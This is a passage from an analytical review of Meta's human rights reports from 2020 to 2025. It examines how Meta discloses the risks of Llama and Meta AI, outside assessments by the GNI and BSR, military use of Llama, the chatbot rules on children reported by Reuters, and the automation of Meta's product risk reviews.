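The campaign for the antisemitism proposal cited a test of how well AI models rebut antisemitic and extremist content, run by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that fights antisemitism. In their memorandum to shareholders, the ADL and JLens, an investment adviser, reported that Llama did worse than many of its peers. Unlike most of the criticism, this result is about what a model does rather than how Meta describes it. But they gave no scores and did not name the version of Llama, and they were using the result to win votes. In the summary of its reply to the proposal, Meta's board defended the company's rules for content on its platforms and did not mention Llama.

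Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) includes Meta in an index of US companies' human rights commitments, with an entry for "Responsible AI". The entry consists of Meta's own statements about Llama's safeguards and its Frontier AI Framework. The index lists the commitments but does not score them.

### The Global Network Initiative's assessment

The most favourable outside judgement is the Global Network Initiative (GNI) board's finding that Meta had made good-faith efforts. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes the two parts of the assessment behind this finding. In the process review, an assessor examines the company's systems, policies and procedures. In the case studies, usually eight, the assessor checks how the company applied these in practice, particularly when governments demanded user data or the removal of content.

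The company chooses its assessor from those the GNI has accredited. It may also write the first draft of most answers and case studies, which the assessor then checks and takes responsibility for. A GNI committee makes an initial determination, and the board makes the final one. Companies sit on the board, but so do civil-society groups, investors and academics, who can discuss confidential cases. The GNI therefore has better evidence of how Meta handles government demands than SMEX or Amnesty had.

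The finding is nonetheless modest. The GNI judges whether a company is making an effort and improving, and says in its *Assessment FAQ* that it cannot determine whether a company of this size acts properly in every case. As of March 2026, the latest public report listed in the GNI's *Assessment Reports* was for 2021/2022, so the finding on Meta was known mainly through Meta's own quotation of it. The review also covered April 2022 to December 2024, a period that ended a week before Meta announced its January 2025 changes.

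The assessment can cover generative AI, but only in part. *Addressing New Trends in Platform Governance and Information Integrity in GNI Assessments* (Aung, 2024) lists issues that the GNI expected case studies to cover, and two of them involve AI. The first is governments' use of generative AI to spread disinformation, where assessors would look for measures such as watermarks and detection tools. The second is government control of AI services, where assessors "may" examine how a company handles censorship demands, such as a demand that Meta AI avoid a political topic. The assessment mostly would not cover red-teaming, discriminatory answers or misuse of a downloaded copy of Llama unless a government was involved.

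Aung's list also includes one of SMEX's complaints. The GNI encourages assessors to check whether companies disclose government requests to remove content under the companies' own rules, and whether users can get a remedy when such a removal is wrong.

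## Where the two sides part, tested against the five editions

Meta and its critics agree on much of what Meta does to make its AI safer, but they disagree about whether the reports let anyone judge the results. Comparing the five editions partly settles this, and not always in the critics' favour.

### Is a 2022 assessment enough for generative AI?

BSR carried out its assessment before Meta had a generative AI product with a mass audience. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 and launched its assistant that September. Meta reported that the assistant had nearly 600 million monthly users by the end of 2024.

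BSR ranked risks partly by how likely they were and how many people they could affect. For Meta AI, that number was zero in 2022. The same criteria could produce a different ranking today, but none of the later editions reports that anyone has reapplied them.

In Meta's favour, the assessment ranked rights, not technologies, and a right such as privacy can be at risk from a chatbot as well as from an advertiser. In the 2022 edition, Meta called the assessment a "foundational program tool" for guiding future risk management, and evidently expected to build on it. In the 2023 edition, Meta said it also looked to guidance from the UN's B-Tech project.

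In November 2023, B-Tech published a taxonomy that explains how generative AI could harm each of ten human rights. Most of them overlap with the eight on Meta's 2022 list, including privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child. But Meta's list leaves out the rights to work, to own property and to take part in culture and science. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator trained on her own pictures would be hard to place under any of Meta's eight. Those risks may still rank lower than the ones Meta chose, but we can't tell from a ranking made before Meta offered such a generator.

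The wording of the risks also fits generative AI poorly. Most of the risks describe a social network, where one person posts something that harms another. In the 2025 edition, the only risk Meta lists under the right to health is "policy-violating content that incites or is intended to cause offline harm". Beside it, Meta describes designing its AI to respond safely when teenagers ask about suicide. A chatbot's bad answer to a teenager is a different kind of problem, because the words come from Meta's own product and can do harm that nobody intended. The UNGPs expect more of a company that causes harm itself than of one whose services other people misuse.

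The 2024 edition has a row for the risk that generative AI might use personal data unexpectedly, which Meta answered with public explanations and an internal privacy review. In the 2025 edition, Meta omits that row and lists Private Processing beside a general risk about "content or behavior on Meta apps". Critics could fairly say that Meta still lists a privacy remedy but no longer names the privacy risk.

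Meta has also dropped rows on topics other than AI. The privacy table in the 2022 edition included targeted advertising and excessive government demands for data, but the 2024 and 2025 privacy tables include neither. Meta seems to choose different examples each year, which makes it less likely that it removed the AI row to hide something. It also means readers cannot work out from the tables what BSR found. Meta could clear this up by publishing BSR's full list of risks and the date the ranking was last reviewed.

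### Findings or only measures?

In the annexes to the 2023 and 2024 editions, Meta lists the human rights impact assessments it has published, in full or in part. One covers end-to-end encryption, and the others cover the Philippines, Myanmar, Indonesia, Cambodia, India, Sri Lanka, and Israel and Palestine. None is about Llama or Meta AI, and Meta does not appear to have published one about either since.

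The 2025 annex has no such list. In that edition's AI section, Meta refers readers to "prior due diligence", but this is the encryption work published in April 2022, before Llama existed.

When an assessment is published, outsiders can check whether Meta acted on it, as they can with its moderation of Arabic. After BSR reviewed how Meta had treated Palestinian content, Meta reported in the 2022 edition that sending posts to reviewers by dialect would make its moderation more precise, and that it was looking into how to do this. In the 2024 edition, Meta reported that the system was running and had led to more reviews and fewer errors in Sudan, though it gave no error rates. There is no published assessment of Llama that outsiders could use in the same way.

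Meta can answer that the UNGPs do not require a separate impact assessment for every product, and that its AI sections contain some findings. In the 2024 edition, for example, Meta says that covert influence campaigns gained only "incremental" productivity from generative AI, and that these gains did not stop Meta from taking them down. This counts as a finding because Meta looked for a particular harm that people feared and reported what it saw.

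Meta gives a reassuring account of its safeguards but does not report which harmful requests still get past them or in which languages they are weakest. The main exception is its description of the October 2023 failures, which people outside the company had found first. Meta has a good reason not to publish prompts that defeat its filters, since others would copy them, but that reason does not apply to overall failure rates.

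Two outside documents suggest what fuller findings could look like. B-Tech's taxonomy connects each right to the ways generative AI might harm it. BSR's 2025 human rights assessment, which is about the industry rather than Meta, covers the whole generative AI value chain, from suppliers and model developers to the organisations and people who use the models. A company using both would name the right at risk, the people affected, the stage at which the harm arises and who could prevent it, and then add its own evidence.

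Suppose someone asks a downloaded copy of Llama for a private person's home address. A useful finding would state:

- how often the model gave a real address in testing;
- whether some groups of people were more exposed than others;
- how far an added filter reduced the problem;
- how much risk remained if the developer left the filter out.

In the 2025 edition, Meta says it filtered the data before training Llama 4. This may be relevant to this case, but Meta does not report what the filtering removed or how well it worked.

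Meta could most easily start by publishing just one of the country reviews it says it did before launching its assistant in new markets, with sensitive passages removed. Readers could then see whether Meta had identified specific harms to specific people or only confirmed that staff had followed a procedure.

### Has disclosure about AI grown or shrunk?

It grew until the 2024 edition and then shrank, although Meta was most open about the risks of open release a year earlier.

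| Edition | Main AI section | Main subjects | Oversight by the board's audit and risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | – | In the executive summary, only a reference to "Responsible AI pillars" | The human rights team is accountable to the committee |
| 2022 | pp. 50–52 | Bias, translation, speech recognition | The committee receives periodic briefings |
| 2023 | pp. 9–12 | Llama 2, open release and its risks, the October 2023 failures | The committee receives periodic briefings |
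| 2024 | pp. 19–24 | Benefits of open release, optional filters, false refusals, country reviews | The human rights director briefed the committee in 2024 |
| 2025 | pp. 19–20 | Llama 4, Private Processing, the Frontier AI Framework | Not mentioned |

In the first edition's executive summary, Meta mentions AI only in a list of company policies. The new technology it singles out there is the metaverse, its planned network of virtual worlds.

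The AI chapter in the 2022 edition is mostly about systems that sort, translate or recognise things. Meta described a model that translates between 200 languages, another that recognises speech in more than 1,100 languages, and new datasets for measuring bias. It was also testing "system cards", which explain to the public how a whole AI system works, starting with the one that ranks Instagram posts.

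Meta gave much of the credit to its Responsible AI team, but the team does not appear in the AI sections of the next three editions. In November 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had broken up the team and moved most of its members to generative AI work. Meta said those employees would continue to support responsible development. The reports do not explain the change.

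From 2024 to 2025, the main AI section shrank from six pages to less than two, a steeper cut than in the report as a whole. Page counts are a rough measure, since layouts differ and the 2025 edition also mentions AI in its risk tables. That edition also adds new material, such as the thresholds Meta uses to judge catastrophic risks. Following individual statements from one edition to the next is more revealing.

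**The risks of open release.** The 2023 edition is the only one in which Meta acknowledges that developers might use Llama unsafely. In the 2024 edition, Meta repeats the case for open release without that acknowledgement, though it describes tools against abuse, which implies that abuse is possible. In the 2025 edition, Meta discusses misuse in general terms but makes no case for or against open release.

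The 2025 edition has no statement like the one in 2024 about country and language reviews before launch, although Meta began bringing the assistant to 41 European countries in March 2025. It also doesn't discuss false refusals or how Meta handles government demands to restrict the assistant's answers.

The 2024 edition is the most specific about board oversight. It reports that Meta's director of human rights briefed the board, and notes that the company's human rights policy commits it to reporting to the board periodically. The 2025 edition names the two executives who oversee the policy but does not mention the board's role.

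Meta's explanation is that it "shortened and simplified" the report. This is a reasonable aim, since the UNGPs call for reports that their readers can use, and few people will read 65 pages. It could well explain why Meta cut the page-long discussion of false refusals. But it explains the other cuts less well, because the acknowledgement about open release, the statement about country reviews and the note on the board briefing would together fill only one short paragraph, and the 2025 edition includes a full page on Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts.

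The linked documents do not fill these gaps either. Meta's developer guide explains how developers can use Llama safely, but it does not describe the risks Meta found in its own products.

None of this shows that Meta stopped doing the work. The director of human rights may have briefed the committee in 2025 as before. If Meta reported on the same short list of items every year, readers could tell whether it had changed its practices or only edited the report differently.

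### Llama and national security

Meta does discuss some controversies in its reports, including its content changes of January 2025. Three controversies about AI receive much less attention.

In November 2024, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Llama's Acceptable Use Policy bans military uses, so Meta had to make an exception. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised.

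Meta argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world standard. Some of its examples were mundane, such as helping aircraft technicians search maintenance documents. In September 2025, Meta extended access to several allied countries in Europe and Asia.

The 2024 edition does not mention the decision, although it falls within the year covered. Meta writes that its Acceptable Use Policy "continues to govern deployments of our open models", without mentioning a large exception. In the 2025 edition, Meta lists "the use of AI for national security" among the subjects discussed around the UN General Assembly. Those words link to the announcement about allies, but the sentence does not mention Llama.

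The right to life is one of Meta's eight priorities, and few decisions about Llama bear on it more directly than allowing military use. A maintenance assistant probably poses little risk to human rights, and governments may insist on secrecy about other uses. But Meta could say which kinds of military use it allows, and whether its human rights staff assessed the exception beforehand, without revealing anything about a particular operation.

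### Chatbot rules on children

In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages about children were mistaken and contradicted its policies. It removed these passages after Reuters asked about them.

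Later that month, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In the 2025 edition, Meta reports protections on the first three subjects and new parental controls, but does not mention romantic conversations or the document.

In the 2024 edition, Meta says that it refined its internal guidelines for acceptable model output that year to "align with international human rights standards". Meta published that statement in December 2025, four months after the Reuters story. Readers who remembered the story would want to know whether these were the same guidelines, since both concerned what Meta's AI may say, but it is not clear whether they were.

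Meta could reply that the 2024 edition covers only 2024 and that the rules became public later. But the same edition has a footnote about the January 2025 content changes and describes progress on BSR's Palestine recommendations up to June 2025. The 2024 cutoff also cannot explain the omission from the 2025 edition.

Meta already publishes the rules that its moderators apply to posts on Facebook and Instagram. If it published the equivalent rules for its chatbots, at least for conversations with minors, outsiders could check whether they respect the rights of the child.

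### Automated risk reviews

In May 2025, the US public radio network NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for product changes, citing internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Until then, human reviewers had made most of these decisions. According to NPR, Meta was considering automation even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

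Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still deal with new and complex issues.

The reviews matter because Meta's account of its due diligence relies on them. In the 2023 edition, Meta said its human rights specialists had used existing product and policy reviews to assess Threads, its text-based social network, before launch. In the 2024 edition, it cited its internal privacy review as part of its response to the risk that generative AI would misuse personal data. In the 2025 edition, it referred to a "responsible product process" for its AI glasses and wristband, but did not say how much of its risk review was automated.

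Automation need not make the reviews worse. Software can apply the same rules to every product, and specialists who no longer check routine changes have more time for difficult ones. The danger is that a change will be wrongly treated as routine. An engineer filling in a questionnaire may not realise that a small change to a chatbot could expose a dissident, a risk that human rights specialists are employed to notice.

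A few figures would help show whether Meta's reassurance is justified: how many AI launches a person reviewed, how often human reviewers overruled an automated decision, and how often the human rights team asked to look at a product the system had classed as low-risk.
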